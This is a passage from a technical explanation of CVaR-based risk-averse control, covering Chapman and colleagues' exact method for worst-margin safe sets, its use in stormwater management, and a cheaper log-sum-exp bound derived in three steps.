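An agent that keeps this target also has no reason to change its plan on reaching A, where the expected shortfall is 150 for the hedge and 200 for the other two actions. It would prefer another plan only if it chose a new target, as it does when it recalculates CVaR from A. In their safety analysis, Chapman and colleagues call such plans pre-commitment strategies. These are optimal as seen from the start, and the agent has to follow them without revision. They also mention an alternative, which treats the problem as a game between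 the agent and its future self.

The method requires a lot of computation because the accumulated reward can take a very large or continuous range of values, while a risk level always lies between 0 and 1. Researchers turned to risk levels partly to avoid this computation. The expected shortfalls don't depend on α, so the same solutions work for every level, but the best target and the resulting policy generally change with α.

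### CVaR of the worst margin

For safety, we track the lowest margin so far, m, instead of the accumulated reward. We again fix a target z and start the recursion from max(z − m, 0). In the four-state example with q = 1/10, the best target for every α above 10% is 1. The expected shortfall below this target is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the CVaR is 1 − 0.4/α, as before.

Chapman and colleagues developed this method for the highest cost of a run, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. They prove that the method is exact for systems with continuous states if the costs are bounded and continuous, the set of controls is compact, and the next state depends continuously on the present state, the control and the disturbance. The method yields a family of risk-averse safe sets, each containing the starting states from which some policy can keep the average of the worst fraction α of maximum costs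 below a chosen limit.

Chapman and colleagues apply their method to stormwater management, where the highest water level of a storm matters more than the sum of the levels over time. Leaving the desired range may be unavoidable in heavy rain, so the probability of staying inside it is not enough to assess the damage. Building pipes for the worst possible discharge may cost too much. With CVaR, a designer can compare the capacity needed for different fractions of the worst storms. The example has only two state variables, and Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that the extra variable for the running maximum limits the method to small systems.

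The other 2021 paper, by Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, gives a cheaper bound that needs no extra variable. It replaces the maximum cost with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For the worst margin Z of a run, we can derive a bound of this kind in three steps:

1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of Z under any reweighting P′ is at least −(1/θ) log E_P′[exp(−θZ)].
2. P′ gives each outcome at most 1/α times its original probability, so E_P′[exp(−θZ)] is at most (1/α)E[exp(−θZ)].
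3. exp(−θZ) is the largest of the numbers exp(−θg(sₜ)) along the run, so it is at most their sum.

Together these give

CVaR_α(Z) ≥ −(1/θ) log( (1/α) E[ Σ exp(−θg(sₜ)) ] )

The expectation is now an ordinary expected sum, which the additive Bellman equation can minimise on the original states. Since α appears only outside the expectation, one solution for a given θ gives bounds for all levels. The bound is conservative, so every state that passes the test belongs to the true risk-averse safe set, but some safe states may fail it.

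The gap between the bound and the exact CVaR depends on θ and α. Over the first three moments of the four-state example with q = 1/10, the bound is −3.00 at α = 10% with θ = 5, which matches the exact value to two decimals. At α = 20%, the best choice of θ gives about −2.48, but the exact CVaR is −1. A longer run adds terms to the sum, and over N moments the third step can lower the bound by up to (1/θ) log N. A larger θ reduces this loss but makes the first two steps depend more on the very worst outcomes.
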